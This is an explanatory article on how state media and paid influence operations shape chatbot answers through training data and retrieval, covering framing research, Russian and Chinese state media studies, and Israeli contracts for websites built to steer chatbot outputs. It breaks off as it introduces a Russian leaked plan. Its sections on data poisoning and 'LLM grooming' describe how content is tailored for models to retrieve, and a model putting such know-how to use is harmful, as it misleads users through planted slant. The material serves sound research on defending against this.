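# State influence operations and AI training data: accurate but slanted content and its effect on model answers

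## What accurate but slanted content is, and how it reaches a chatbot

Accurate but slanted content is text that makes true statements but leads readers to a one-sided conclusion through its selection of facts, wording or omissions. Governments publish a lot of it, mostly as ordinary news. The large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude learn from huge collections of web text and often search the web while they answer. Government news is plentiful on the web and usually free to read, so a government's choice of facts can end up in a chatbot's answer, whether or not anyone planned it.

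Take the question of whom Crimea belongs to. Russia seized the peninsula from Ukraine in 2014 and has held it since. A chatbot could reply:

> Russia has governed Crimea since March 2014. In a referendum that month, 97 per cent of voters chose to join Russia, according to the official count. The peninsula had belonged to the Russian part of the Soviet Union until 1954, and the Russian navy founded its Black Sea Fleet there in 1783. A road bridge has linked Crimea to Russia since 2018.

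It could also reply:

> Russian troops took control of Crimea before any vote. The UN General Assembly then voted 100 to 11 to treat the referendum as invalid and Crimea as part of Ukraine. Few governments recognise Russia's claim. In 2016 a court under Russian control banned the Mejlis, the representative body of the Crimean Tatars.

Every sentence in both replies is true. Someone who read only the referendum reply would probably think the matter settled, and someone who read only the UN reply would think of an occupation. The referendum reply leaves out the soldiers, and the UN reply leaves out the 58 states that abstained. The referendum reply is more slanted because the soldiers' presence changes what the 97 per cent means, while the abstentions only make a large majority look less overwhelming.

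Real coverage shows a similar split. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, collected state media articles from web text used to train models and broke the Russian and Ukrainian ones into stand-alone statements. In the two countries' own languages, Russian outlets supplied 96 per cent of the statements about the bridge and 65 per cent of those about the referendum, while Ukrainian outlets supplied 68 per cent of those about the Mejlis. The wording also differed. In English, Russian outlets wrote that Crimea "rejoined Russia", and Ukrainian outlets wrote that Russia "annexed" it. The researchers did not check whether the statements were true, so the results are evidence only about selection and wording.

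### Misleading without lying

Yi (2026), in *RCMN*, defines a message's misleadingness as the distance between the interpretation it encourages and the one that the evidence and context warrant, whether or not its individual statements are true. Yi's example is a post that used accurate American poverty figures to encourage readers to credit Donald Trump's policies with lowering poverty and blame Joe Biden's for raising it. The post gave too little weight to the pandemic and the temporary relief programmes that came with it.

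A weakness of this definition is that someone has to judge what the evidence warrants. Yi relies on the analyses of professional fact-checkers, which works reasonably well for poverty statistics. But in a territorial dispute the governments disagree about the baseline itself, and a scorer who adopts one side's baseline will find most of the slant on the other side.

Communication researchers' older term for how such messages work is framing, which Entman (1993), in *Framing*, defines as selecting some parts of reality and making them more salient (easier to notice and remember, or more meaningful) to promote a particular view of what the problem is, what caused it, who is to blame or what should follow. What a frame omits can matter as much as what it includes. Entman describes an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between two programmes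 against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. One had a certain outcome and the other was a gamble with the same average result. Of the people told that the certain programme would save 200, 72 per cent chose it, compared with 22 per cent of those told that 400 would die under it.

Entman adds that reporters can follow the rules of objective journalism and scatter some opposing facts through a story without changing its dominant frame. He also warns that a frame's presence in a text doesn't prove that it affects readers, who bring their own ideas to it. Likewise, slant in training text may or may not show up in a language model's answers, so researchers need to measure whether it does.

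*Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) defines paltering as the active use of true statements to create a false impression. Unlike framing, which can be unconscious, paltering is always conscious. The paper distinguishes it from lying by omission, where the deceiver stays silent, and from lying by commission, where the deceiver says something false. Its best-known example is Bill Clinton, who said of Monica Lewinsky in January 1998 that "there is not a sexual relationship". The present tense made the sentence true, because the relationship had ended months before.

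A press officer who quotes the referendum figure to make readers forget the soldiers is paltering, while an editor who quotes it because they sincerely think the referendum is what matters is framing. Both may publish the same article, in which case a model is trained on the same words either way. Slant is the broader term because it describes the text, whatever the writer intended.

A text can be slanted without leaving anything out. In *JANUS*, Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026) gave language models six facts about a decision, three in favour and three against, once with a neutral instruction and once with an institutional goal such as raising enrolment. Across 160 invented scenarios and 12 model set-ups, the goal rarely changed which facts the models included. It mostly moved favourable facts earlier and shifted the wording towards the goal. Evidence about true statements is rare in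 this field, but the slant here came from an instruction, so the experiment can't show whether slanted training text has a similar effect.

### Which outlets count as state media

State media are news outlets that a government owns, runs or heavily influences. Li and colleagues use the term broadly, including the BBC as well as RT, the Russian state's international broadcaster. Media Manipulation Casebook's *State-controlled media* uses a narrower definition that excludes the BBC and Canada's CBC because they have editorial freedom despite receiving public funds.

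State Media Monitor, a database of state and public outlets worldwide, uses a finer scale. Its *State Media Matrix* sorts outlets by three factors: funding (whether direct state support makes up at least half of the budget), governance (whether the government owns a majority of the outlet or fills most of its board on political grounds), and editorial independence (whether journalists can make editorial decisions independently). The last is the hardest to assess. Combinations of these factors give seven models, which the table below describes roughly as Dragomir and Jasin (2025) do in *Independence Under Siege*. The table's last column gives the two labels to which Li and colleagues reduce the seven.

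| Model | The state's hold on money and management | Who decides coverage | Reduced label |
|---|---|---|---|
| State controlled | Funds and manages the outlet | Government | Controlled |
| Captured public or state-managed | Owns or manages it | Government | Controlled |
| Captured private | No formal ownership; leverage through contracts and advertising | Government | Controlled |
| Independent, state-funded and state-managed | Funds and manages it | Newsroom | Independent |
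| Independent, state-funded | Funds it | Newsroom | Independent |
| Independent, state-managed | Owns or manages it, with most income from elsewhere | Newsroom | Independent |
| Independent public | Rules insulate both from the government | Newsroom | Independent |

An outlet counts as state-controlled here only if the government directs its editorial line. A broadcaster is therefore independent if officials keep out of its coverage, even if the state funds and manages it, while a private newspaper whose coverage officials direct is state-controlled. Of the 606 outlets in the 2025 survey, Dragomir and Jasin classify 512 as state-controlled, including 392 in the strictest category. Only 19 are fully independent public media.

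Using two labels instead of seven makes counting easier, but it gives some very different outlets the same label. Voice of America, the US government's international broadcaster, moved to the strictest category in 2025, after the Trump administration brought its parent agency under direct control. Li and colleagues apply the 2025 labels to every year of their data, so they count a Voice of America article from 2014 as controlled, a limitation they acknowledge.

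The labels also describe who directs an outlet, not whether a given article is slanted or false. Independent newsrooms frame stories too. Entman observes that in the debate before the 1991 Gulf War, American news offered two remedies, war now or sanctions with war probably later, and left out negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait. Non-government outlets also publish government copy. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) therefore study "state-coordinated media", meaning news that a state scripts or curates, regardless of who publishes it.

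### Two routes to an answer

Text from any of these sources can reach a chatbot through training or through retrieval.

Training is the slower route. It begins with crawlers, programs that follow links across the web and save the pages they find. The best-known public collection is Common Crawl, whose monthly releases hold about two billion pages each, according to *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), an audit by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab). Which pages get in depends partly on how publishers run their sites. Some publishers tell crawlers to stay away. Common Crawl's crawler doesn't run the scripts that some sites use to load their articles, so it saves those pages without the article text. State outlets rarely charge readers, so their pages tend to be open.

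Developers then filter the crawl by removing duplicates and scoring pages for quality. They discard much of the material, so a page in Common Crawl may never reach a particular model. These filters are good at catching spam and garbled text, but a cleanly edited report from a state news agency presumably passes them easily.

The text that remains becomes the pretraining corpus, the large body of text from which a model first learns. During pretraining, software feeds the model passages and adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that it predicts each next word a little better. The model learns statistical patterns, including which phrases tend to follow others and what tone people use when writing about a subject. If most sentences about Crimea in some language say that it "rejoined" Russia, the model becomes more likely to use that verb in that language.

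Post-training then turns the raw model into an assistant. Developers train it further on sample answers and on judgements of which answers are better, which may make it more cautious on disputed subjects. This partly masks what the model learned earlier but does not erase it. DFRLab ran its tests on a raw model because post-training hides the patterns that an investigator wants to see.

Retrieval is faster. The chatbot's software turns the user's question into a search, fetches documents and gives them to the model with the question. An article can therefore shape answers within hours of being published, even if the outlet was not in the model's training data. Both routes can affect the same answer, because the model interprets the fetched pages using what it learned in training.

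An operator who distrusts a website can immediately block a chatbot from retrieving it. For text that a model has already learned, DFRLab sees no fix short of full retraining. That slightly overstates the problem, since further training can change how a model answers, but nobody can remove a single article from a finished model the way one deletes a file. A chatbot can also cite a page it retrieved, which lets a suspicious reader check who published it. *Language Models Trained on State Media Sources Launder Propaganda* (Hendrix, 2026) quotes Waight and colleagues as saying that training, by contrast, "severs information and opinion from their source".

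### Poisoning, grooming and influence that nobody planned

Data poisoning means placing text where a model will learn from it or retrieve it, in order to change the model's behaviour. Security specialists sometimes use the term only for attacks during training. Vassilev, for example, lists poisoning among training-time attacks in a presentation for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

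"LLM grooming" (LLM stands for large language model) is a newer and looser label. It comes from the American Sunlight Project's *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025), which applied it to the Pravda network, a large group of websites that repost pro-Kremlin material. The project used the term to mean placing propaganda online in bulk so that models will absorb it and repeat its view of the world. Companies also adjust their web pages to suit search engines and chatbots, but the American Sunlight Project distinguishes grooming by its malign intent. It treats grooming as similar to data poisoning but more covert. DFRLab uses "AI poisoning" and "LLM grooming" more or less interchangeably, and extends them to search results.

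Both labels imply a purpose, but content can affect chatbots without one. Waight and colleagues found that models answer more favourably about governments in the languages of countries with less press freedom, and their work on China points to training data as the likely path. In a passage quoted in Blueprint for Free Speech's *State media control generates regime-friendly chatbot responses*, they describe the influence so far as "indirect and unintentional". A government that censors newspapers to manage its own citizens also affects what text exists in its language, even if it never considers chatbots. In Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, the researchers report no evidence of deliberate attempts in the past but see every reason to expect them in future. Their study measures how favourable the answers are, not whether they are false, accurate but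 one-sided, or fair.

In some ways the unplanned kind is harder to deal with, because there is no campaign to expose and no set of purpose-built websites to block. Part of the slant also comes from censorship that kept critical articles from being written, and developers can't supply that missing criticism by filtering pages out of a corpus.

Fact-checkers can test a false claim and publish a verdict, and auditors can then ask a chatbot about the claim and count how often it repeats the falsehood. This method misses text that is true but one-sided. Every sentence in the referendum reply would pass a fact-check, so none would appear on a list of false claims. Most of the misleading public messages that Yi examined involved something other than outright fabrication, with omission and unsupported inference among the common mechanisms. Yi drew the messages from material that fact-checkers had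 already chosen to investigate, so the proportions may not carry over to state news.

Blocking the publisher instead discards true reports along with the slant, and it misses government copy in other publishers' newspapers. To catch the slant in the referendum reply, a checker has to know about the soldiers and be ready to argue that the answer should have mentioned them.

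## How states slant the news while keeping the facts true

State newsroom editors can produce something like the referendum reply by choosing which subjects to cover and when, leaving out awkward facts, assigning credit and blame, using loaded words, or printing a text that many other papers are also printing. Researchers have documented all of these methods, mostly in Russia and China, though some are also familiar in democracies.

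The political scientists Arturas Rozenas and Denis Stukal, writing in the Comparative Politics Newsletter (2018), distinguish hard from soft manipulation. Hard manipulation misrepresents checkable facts, as when an outlet hides bad news or turns it into good news. Soft manipulation reports the facts accurately but influences how people interpret them, either by surrounding bad news with distracting material or by selectively assigning responsibility for it. They expect governments to rely more on soft manipulation over time, since people with many sources of information can catch an outlet that hides or falsifies facts.

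Rozenas and Stukal class omission as hard manipulation because it deprives people of a fact. But an article that omits a fact may still contain only true sentences, as the referendum reply does.

### Choice of topics

*Izvestia* is one of Russia's most widely read newspapers and, after a brief period of autonomy, came under strong government influence. *Framing and Agenda-setting in Russian News* (Field, Kliger and colleagues, 2018) analysed 118,532 of its articles from 2003 to 2016. The share of articles that mentioned the United States at least twice tended to be higher in years when Russian GDP was lower, with a correlation of −0.83 (−1 is a perfect inverse relationship). That figure rests on only 14 years, but the pattern also appears with quarterly GDP (−0.69) and the monthly level of the Russian stock market (−0.54). The exception was 2008, when the United States had a financial crisis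 and a presidential election, and coverage of it was high even though Russian GDP peaked.

The researchers then read sample articles from the months after market falls. Some focused on American wrongdoing, such as the Guantanamo Bay prison or the conduct of troops in Iraq. Others described terrorist threats to the United States or compared its weapons unfavourably with Russia's. Some of this was opinion (one article called a campaign in Iraq "barbaric"), and the researchers did not check the factual parts, so their evidence concerns only what *Izvestia* chose to write about. But a newspaper can report accurately on Guantanamo and still use the story to fill space that might have gone to the Russian economy.

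During the 2008 economic crisis, Russian television channels ignored or played down the trouble at home while reporting bluntly on the turmoil in the United States, according to The Moscow Times' *Economic Crisis Will Not Be Televised*. Some outlets outside state control also glossed over the Russian crisis.

Democracies offer examples too. Rozenas and Stukal cite research by Andrea De Angelis and Alessandro Vecchiato on Italy under Silvio Berlusconi, where the media emphasized entertainment more when politics was going badly. Fact-checking can't catch this kind of slant, because the celebrity stories that replace political ones can be accurate.

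Li and colleagues' comparison of Russian and Ukrainian media shows how uneven topic choice can be across countries. It covers 269,001 articles from outlets that State Media Monitor classifies as controlled. Of the English articles, 215,984 came from Russian outlets, chiefly RT, Sputnik and the news agency TASS, and 4,066 came from Ukrainian outlets, nearly all from the agency Ukrinform. The researchers used software to group the articles' statements into topics, and more than 1,100 of the 1,476 English topics contain only statements from Russian outlets.

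Much of that gap exists because the Russian collection is about 50 times larger, but size probably doesn't explain all of it. Every topic the software formed had at least 200 statements, so if the Ukrainian statements had been spread evenly across topics, even a topic with only 200 would have contained three or four. Instead, they were concentrated in Ukrainian subjects, such as the Donbas region and the Holodomor, the famine of the 1930s. Russian outlets also wrote about Edward Snowden's asylum and the Libyan civil war. The collections in the two countries' own languages are closer in size, and 236 of 247 topics contain statements from both sides.

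So the imbalance is mostly in what the two states publish for foreigners. Someone who relied on their English-language outlets would get Russia's account of Libya but no Ukrainian one. Many other publishers cover Libya in English, and how much the imbalance affects a model depends on how much of their work is in its training data.

### Timing

If *Izvestia*'s editors were distracting readers from bad economic news, the stories about the United States should come after the downturns. Field and colleagues tested this on monthly percentage changes with a Granger test, which checks whether the past values of one series help to predict another, beyond what the second series' own past predicts. A 10 per cent fall in the Russian stock index predicted a rise of about 3 per cent in the share of articles on the United States the following month. Falls two months earlier made no detectable difference,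 and coverage of the United States didn't predict the market. Words related to terrorism and America's enemies also became more common after a fall.

A Granger test can't rule out a common cause. A war or an American banking crisis might push down Russian shares and then fill any newspaper's foreign pages for weeks. The study also doesn't compare *Izvestia* with an independent Russian paper.

Adiguzel's *Propaganda during Economic Crises* (2025) compares pro-government and opposition media in Turkey, using 700,000 articles published over two and a half years by two major newspapers and an online outlet. During an economic crisis, pro-government outlets increased their coverage of foreign economies by 48 per cent. Readers' exposure to negative news about foreign economies rose by 83 per cent in pro-government media compared with opposition media. Opposition journalists had the same foreign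 events to report, so those events alone are a poor explanation for the difference. In what Adiguzel calls "reference point adjustment", bad news from abroad, even when true, makes the situation at home look better by comparison.

A true figure can also mislead because it is out of date. On 16 December 2014 the rouble was collapsing. Amos (2014), in *Russian Media Downplay Extent of Ruble Crisis*, describes that day's six o'clock bulletin on Channel One, the largest state-controlled television channel. The anchor admitted that the rouble had hit "historic lows", but the on-screen table gave the central bank's official rate of 61.15 roubles to the dollar when the market rate had already passed 71.94, so a dollar cost about 18 per cent more than the table showed. The bulletin also put the rouble second, after a school attack in Pakistan that killed 135 people, but an editor with no political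 motive could easily have chosen the same order.

### Omission

Two months earlier, on 6 October, the rouble had fallen to a new low of 40 to the dollar. Neither Channel One nor Rossia-1, the other main state channel, mentioned it on its main evening news, according to The Moscow Times' *Putin Stance on Ruble Crisis Echoed by Russian State Media*.

One bulletin is an anecdote, so Rozenas and Stukal looked for a pattern. They collected 305,061 Channel One news reports from January 1999 to July 2016 and compared them with economic data that the channel doesn't produce: the stock index, the exchange rate, the oil price and inflation. Any news outlet pays more attention to big movements than to small ones. An impartial outlet should cover big falls as often as big rises, so a graph of coverage against the size and direction of the movement should look like a U. If an outlet hides bad news, the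 bad side of the U sags. (Some Western media lean the other way, since bad news sells.)

Channel One was as likely to discuss the stock market on a terrible day as on a very good one, and the results for inflation and the exchange rate were similar. Rozenas and Stukal also hired people to judge whether each report showed an indicator in a positive or negative light. The judgements followed the indicator's real performance, so the channel wasn't presenting bad news as good.

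This is consistent with the October anecdote. The researchers recorded whether the channel reported on an indicator at all that day, not how prominent the report was, so a record low reported at noon and dropped by the evening would count as covered. The figure is also a 17-year average, so the channel could have left bad news out of quite a few evening broadcasts without changing it much.

In an interview for Stats and Stories' *How Autocrats Use Statistics*, Rozenas said that Russian state media do censor news of protests and of corruption among officials. He thinks they treat these subjects differently because viewers are less likely to find out about them on their own. Anyone who buys groceries knows that prices have gone up, but someone in a distant province may never learn of a protest in St Petersburg.

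That is worrying for the geopolitical questions people ask chatbots. Hardly anyone outside Crimea can check from personal experience who was guarding the polling stations in 2014. The method also depends on an outside record of what happened. A stock index provides one for every trading day, but territorial disputes have no comparable daily series.

### Credit and blame

Rozenas and Stukal found no sign of hidden or falsified economic news, then examined how Channel One explained the news. They randomly sampled 6,706 of 13,173 news fragments about the Russian economy and had 544 Russian speakers read them online. The readers judged whether each fragment contained good or bad news, and whether it attributed that news to Vladimir Putin, other Russian officials, foreign governments, or foreign businesses and economies.

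Channel One credited Putin with about a quarter of all the good news. It attributed almost none of the bad news to him, and Rozenas told Stats and Stories that this share was statistically indistinguishable from zero over 17 years that included two recessions. The channel attributed a larger share of the bad news than of the good news to foreign powers.

This study is probably the best evidence of accurate but slanted content from any state outlet, because the researchers tested the underlying facts against independent data. It is also evidence that a slant can be present across a whole archive but invisible in a single report. One story that credits a president with a good harvest seems normal, and the pattern shows only in a tally over many years. A language model learns from the archive as a whole, so it could pick up the pattern, but the study can't show whether it does.

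Propagandists have long understood the value of slanting true facts. The Comparative Politics Newsletter article quotes guidelines from 1927 in which the Nazi party told its propagandists to "take truth and only truth as the foundation". Nazi propagandists lied a great deal in practice, but Joseph Goebbels repeatedly argued for interpreting facts, including bad news, to fit the ideology. Lenin, too, wanted propagandists to explain unemployment as a result of capitalism.

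Dmitry Kiselyov, a prominent Russian state television presenter, did much the same with the rouble in 2014. The Moscow Times reports that he blamed its fall on global economic shifts, "the civil war in Ukraine", Western sanctions and Russia's dependence on oil. He did not list government policy. Each cause he named may have played a part, but the sanctions and the war both had a good deal to do with government policy.

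American politicians do this as well. In August 2023 Jim Justice, then governor of West Virginia, posted a message, included in Yi's dataset, that credit card debt had passed $1 trillion for the first time. The figure came from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, and Justice linked it to "Bidenomics". But in a growing economy with rising prices, debt will reach a record in dollars sooner or later under any president. Americans can easily find a channel that argues the reverse, whereas the Russian state, as Rozenas points out, has close to a monopoly on television.

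### Wording

Two outlets can report the same facts about an event in words that imply opposite conclusions. The comparison by Li and colleagues has many such pairs of words besides "rejoined" and "annexed", and the table gives some from the English-language articles.

| Subject | Russian outlets | Ukrainian outlets |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 referendum | Crimea's parliament "voted overwhelmingly" to hold it | It took place "under pressure from the Russian military" |
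| Sergey Aksyonov, Crimea's Russian-backed leader | His official title and policy initiatives | Head of a "puppet government" |
| Kerch Strait Bridge | Technical specifications and construction milestones | A link to "illegally-annexed" territory |
| Naval clash of November 2018 | Ukrainian vessels "illegally traversed the Russian maritime border" | Russian ships "fired on and seized three Ukrainian vessels" |

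In the entry on the naval clash, the word "illegally" presupposes an answer to the main dispute while appearing to report a detail. Whether the Ukrainian ships crossed a Russian border illegally depends partly on who owns the waters off Crimea.

The contrast is more striking because the researchers produced these statements by telling a language model to keep the factual content of each article and discard opinion, speculation, hyperbole and editorial commentary. The loaded words survived because they were grammatically part of the factual claims. A developer who tried to clean state media by removing the opinion would presumably be left with similar loaded wording.

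The model also rewrote each sentence to stand alone and may have changed a few words. It translated statements from Russian and Ukrainian articles into English, so the verbs in those statements partly reflect the translation. The pairs are selected examples, and the study doesn't report how often each side used each phrase.

### One script in many newspapers

In China, the central government sometimes writes news articles. The Communist Party's Publicity Department supplies a script, and both party and commercial newspapers publish it under a central directive. In earlier work, Hannah Waight, Yin Yuan and others had traced newspaper articles back to such scripts, which gave Waight and colleagues a set of 530,694 scripted articles.

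Scripts in commercial papers are especially useful to the state. Readers who discount the party press may trust a city newspaper. If ten papers carry the same account, readers may also think ten newsrooms reached it independently.

The researchers' other source is Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that supplied another 198,872 articles. The technology company Alibaba developed it, reportedly in coordination with the Publicity Department. The app aims to teach Xi Jinping Thought, the president's official doctrine, and shows users approved content from official sources. Here the state exerts its influence openly, by choosing the material, much of which other outlets produced.

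Waight and colleagues did not test whether the articles are true, but many could be. Leaders and political meetings are among the most tightly controlled subjects in Chinese news, and a report on a party congress can get every name, date and vote right while leaving out critics.

Repetition also makes a text more likely to enter a language model's training data, since each copy on the web gives crawlers another chance to save it. Developers remove duplicates, but they may miss a copy if a newspaper has trimmed the script or added a local paragraph. Collections used for training do contain a lot of scripted text.

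### Where slant becomes falsehood

Some of these techniques come close to being false. Ukrainians did fight on both sides of what Kiselyov called the "civil war in Ukraine", but the phrase leaves out Russia's own role in the fighting, and many people would call it simply false. Similarly, it is easy to check that the economy grew, but the claim that it grew because of the president's policies could well be wrong, although few fact-checkers could prove it wrong.

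Yi provides the most useful rough estimate of how often misleading messages depend on invention. Of 2,052 fact-checked messages to which annotators assigned a main misleading mechanism, 330 (16 per cent) relied on fabrication or alteration. Another 509 relied on unsupported inference and 361 on omission or selective presentation. These last two mechanisms, which together account for 42 per cent of the messages, can mislead using only true statements. Most of the rest involved exaggeration, material placed in the wrong context, or words attributed to the wrong person, which usually require something false.

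The messages Yi classified came mainly from American politicians and social media accounts. State news agencies publish a lot of routine copy that no fact-checker would look at, so the fabricated share of their output may well be lower. Yi also assigned each message one main mechanism, which hides cases where a message used several.

Rozenas's account of Russian television points to another kind of mixing, in which the same channel reports accurate economic figures and doesn't cover protests. Accurate economic reports can build trust that the channel relies on when it covers something viewers can't check. But neither study measures how often a state outlet combines true and false statements in one article, so neither shows how common this is in influence operations.

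### Which does more harm to human readers?

Slanted content can change people's minds even when it is accurate. The best evidence for this comes from research on vaccine content. Allen, Watts and Rand (2024) reasoned in *Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook* that the harm a link does depends on both how persuasive it is and how many people see it.

In experiments with 18,725 people in all, the researchers showed participants headlines from 130 stories about COVID-19 vaccines and measured how the headlines changed their intention to get vaccinated. The more a headline suggested that the vaccine was dangerous to health, the more it lowered that intention. The researchers then used crowd ratings and machine learning to predict the effect of 13,206 links that had circulated widely on Facebook in the first three months of the vaccine rollout in 2021,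 and combined each prediction with the number of people who had viewed the link.

MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024) reports that flagged falsehoods did more damage per view than sceptical content that fact-checkers had not flagged. But flagged posts received only 0.3 per cent of the 2.7 billion views in the study, and the unflagged sceptical content reduced vaccination intentions 46 times as much in total. The most viewed link was a mainstream news story about a doctor who died two weeks after vaccination. The article acknowledged that the cause of death was uncertain, but the headline strongly implied that the vaccine was responsible. It had 54.9 million views, more than six times as many as all the flagged misinformation combined.

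Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation* illustrates the contrast with a false post about microchips in the vaccine and a factual article about a rare death. The examples are fair, but the study compared flagged content with unflagged content, and unflagged content can also be false. Fact-checkers miss some false claims, and 5 per cent of views went to sites with low credibility ratings. The figure of 46 is also a prediction about intentions based on headlines. The researchers did not observe who got vaccinated.

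Rozenas describes a natural experiment on state media in Ukraine. After the Ukrainian government took Russian channels off cable in 2014, some people near the border could still pick up the analogue signal, depending largely on the terrain. Those who had access and watched were more likely to vote for pro-Russian parties. Russian television at the time mixed slant with falsehood, so the result can't separate their effects. It still suggests that state news can sway people even while their country is in conflict with that state.

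### Do the vaccine findings carry over to models?

The ratio of 46 certainly doesn't carry over to training data, because it comes mostly from the difference in views. A crawler collects the doctor story, with its 54.9 million readers, as one page, and does the same with a false post that nobody opened. A text's influence in training depends on how many copies and variants of it exist and how many of them survive filtering. That favours anyone who publishes in bulk. State news agencies do so with accurate copy, but a network of websites can do it with lies, so falsehoods could take up a larger share of a training corpus than they did of Facebook views.

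Each item may also influence a model more or less than it influences people. Many Facebook users saw only the doctor story's headline, while a model in training would normally get the article too, including the sentence about the uncertain cause of death. In that respect, a model is harder to mislead than someone who reads only the headline. It loses this advantage when a slanted article omits the inconvenient fact altogether.

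People also have a defence that a model in pretraining lacks. In the same issue of the Comparative Politics Newsletter, the political scientist Carlo Horz describes a mathematical model in which people think harder about a message the further its rhetoric strays from the available information. This pushes propagandists to exaggerate real facts rather than make wild claims. In pretraining, the software adjusts the weights to predict a wild claim just as it does for a sober one, so lies might lose less of their force on a model than on a person.

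A model trained on the web also learns from the many articles debunking the microchip story, while few people write rebuttals of an accurate report from a state news agency. This seems to me the strongest reason to expect slanted reports to be relatively effective at influencing models, though it is an argument rather than a measurement.

In the closest experiment, Waight and colleagues further trained a model on different kinds of Chinese text. Articles scripted by the government made its answers more favourable to China's government than other state-controlled news matched for topic and date did, so the way a story is written matters as well as its subject. But they did not sort the articles into true and false. Repeating the vaccine comparison for models would require training one copy of a model on false articles and another on the same amount of accurate but slanted text about the same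 events, then comparing their answers.

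## Operations designed to influence AI systems

Chinese officials scripted those articles for newspaper readers, and any effect on a chatbot was a by-product. Some governments and their contractors now deliberately target chatbots, though the evidence for this varies in quality. A signed contract that mentions chatbots is about the strongest evidence available. A leaked plan is nearly as good if reporters can authenticate it, although it may never have been carried out. Operators' public boasts are weaker, because operators have sponsors to impress. The weakest evidence is an inference from how a website looks or behaves, and the case against the best-known operation, the Pravda network, rests mostly on such inferences.

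### Israel's contract with Clock Tower X

In the United States, people who do political work for a foreign government must generally register under the Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA) and file their contracts and copies of what they publish. On 18 September 2025 Brad Parscale, Donald Trump's former campaign manager, registered for his firm Clock Tower X's $6 million contract, according to Sludge's *Israel's New U.S. Influence Campaigns Target TikTok, Churches and ChatGPT* (2025). The client was the advertising group Havas, acting for the State of Israel.

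Responsible Statecraft reported that the contract required the firm to produce "websites and content to deliver GPT framing results on GPT conversations". GPT is the name of OpenAI's models and probably stands here for chatbots in general. It is unclear what a "framing result" would be, or how Israel would know it had got one. Chatbots were only part of the job, and at least 80 per cent of the content was for young people on TikTok, YouTube, podcasts and similar outlets, with a target of 50 million impressions a month. Even so, the contract is probably the clearest documentary evidence of a state paying someone to change how chatbots present a subject.

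Parscale confirmed the aim to reporters. Washington Examiner's *Israel funds front websites in attempt to push ChatGPT* lists 11 websites that the firm set up, each with its own speciality, such as Econora for economic cooperation and Justorium for law. All of them carry a notice that Clock Tower X runs them on behalf of Israel, but a chatbot that uses a page may not pass that on.

Parscale's team also built a mock AI platform to study what chatbots pick up. It favoured tightly organised pages with solid sources and a factual tone, according to Axios' *Trump alum helps Israel mount AI influence campaign* (2026). Scott Stouffer, whose company Market Brew did the technical work, told Axios that nobody can persuade an AI system directly and described the aim as "making sure your facts are eligible to be part of it". He was describing retrieval rather than training. If the team's finding is right,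 operators who want chatbots to cite their content have a practical reason to publish accurate but slanted material rather than fabrications.

One of the sites, Culturavia (2026), contrasts the hardships of Christians across much of the Middle East with their situation in Israel, where the Christian population "has steadily grown since the establishment of the state". The number of Christians has grown, but the rest of the population grew faster, largely through Jewish immigration, and the Christian share fell from about 3 per cent in 1949 to under 2 per cent today. If a chatbot repeated only the quoted claim, a reader would probably think the Christian share had grown too.

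Other articles in the network are closer to advocacy. The Washington Examiner found pieces arguing that the war with Iran was necessary and that Iran provoked it. Parscale says that the sites correct "demonstrably false claims by Iran". No one has published a fact-check of the whole network, so the share of false statements on it is unknown.

The budget has grown a lot, but not all of it can be assumed to be for influencing chatbots. In a June 2026 filing, Clock Tower X (2026) disclosed payments of $4.5 million a month from April to October, or $31.5 million in total, for "Digital Advertising". In the filing, Parscale described the work as part of a nationwide campaign against antisemitism and did not mention GPT. The firm is still publishing, and the FARA register lists 16 filings of its informational materials in July 2026 alone.

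### A think tank for chatbots

Israel's government advertising agency, LaPam, has a second arrangement, again through Havas, with the New York media company Piro. The Jerusalem Post found two work orders in the filings, one for a $900,000 "Digital Storytelling Pilot" and one for $100,000 to produce "accurate, substantiated, and accessible content" about Israel and related subjects. Piro distributes the reports of the Hanover Institute for Public Policy, a website that looks like a think tank's. The filings don't show how much of the money went to Hanover.

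Hanover published more than 100 unsigned articles in under a month, according to 404 Media's *Israel Is Running a Synthetic Think Tank to Influence AI Search Results*. Each headline is a question, and the articles cite real sources without linking to them. One article, on whether there is a policy of starvation in Gaza, notes that six documents from five bodies assert this, then calls the total "a count of assertions, not a change in the kind of evidence available". An organisation's finding does differ from a court's, but this argument lets the writer dismiss all six documents together without weighing what each found.

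Statistics can have a similar effect. The Hanover Institute for Public Policy's *Anti-Zionism Antisemitism?* (2026) concedes at the start of its summary that research "does not settle" whether anti-Zionism is antisemitism. It then reports that a statistical model "explains over 55% of anti-Israel attitudes". Such a figure normally means that the model's variables together account for that share of the differences in attitude between respondents. A hurried reader, or a chatbot summarising the page, could easily turn it into a claim that antisemitism causes more than half of all hostility to Israel.

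Israel's sponsorship is documented, and Hanover says that it does not call itself "independent, nonpartisan or neutral". There is good but indirect evidence that it writes for chatbots. The site includes a file meant to help language models read it, and Piro sells a service called "AI Story Optimization". Hanover also released more than 30 reports on both 12 and 13 August, more than human readers are likely to want. The AI-detection tool Pangram classified the three articles that 404 Media tested as entirely machine-written. However, the work order for the larger project mentions only "digital and social media platforms".

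Israel is prominent in this evidence partly because its contractors comply with American disclosure law. No Chinese or Gulf contract with similar wording about chatbots seems to have become public, but a Chinese ministry that hires a Chinese company doesn't have to file anything in Washington. Western firms also do comparable work. beSpacific's *London PR firm rewrites Wikipedia for governments and billionaires* (2026) reports the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's finding that partners at a London public relations firm ordered paid edits to Wikipedia. Chatbots rely heavily on Wikipedia, so such edits could reach them even if the clients had only human readers in mind.

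### Project 2026

The Social Design Agency is a private Moscow company that the United States, Britain and the European Union have sanctioned for supporting Kremlin-directed disinformation. The Bloomberg article *Russia's wiki warfare tries to distort reality, documents show* (Baker and Bengani, 2026) describes 73 leaked files dating from May 2023 to April 2026. The files include plans, under the name Project 2026, for a network of Wikipedia-style reference sites, media outlets and fake think tanks that would influence both people and chatbots.

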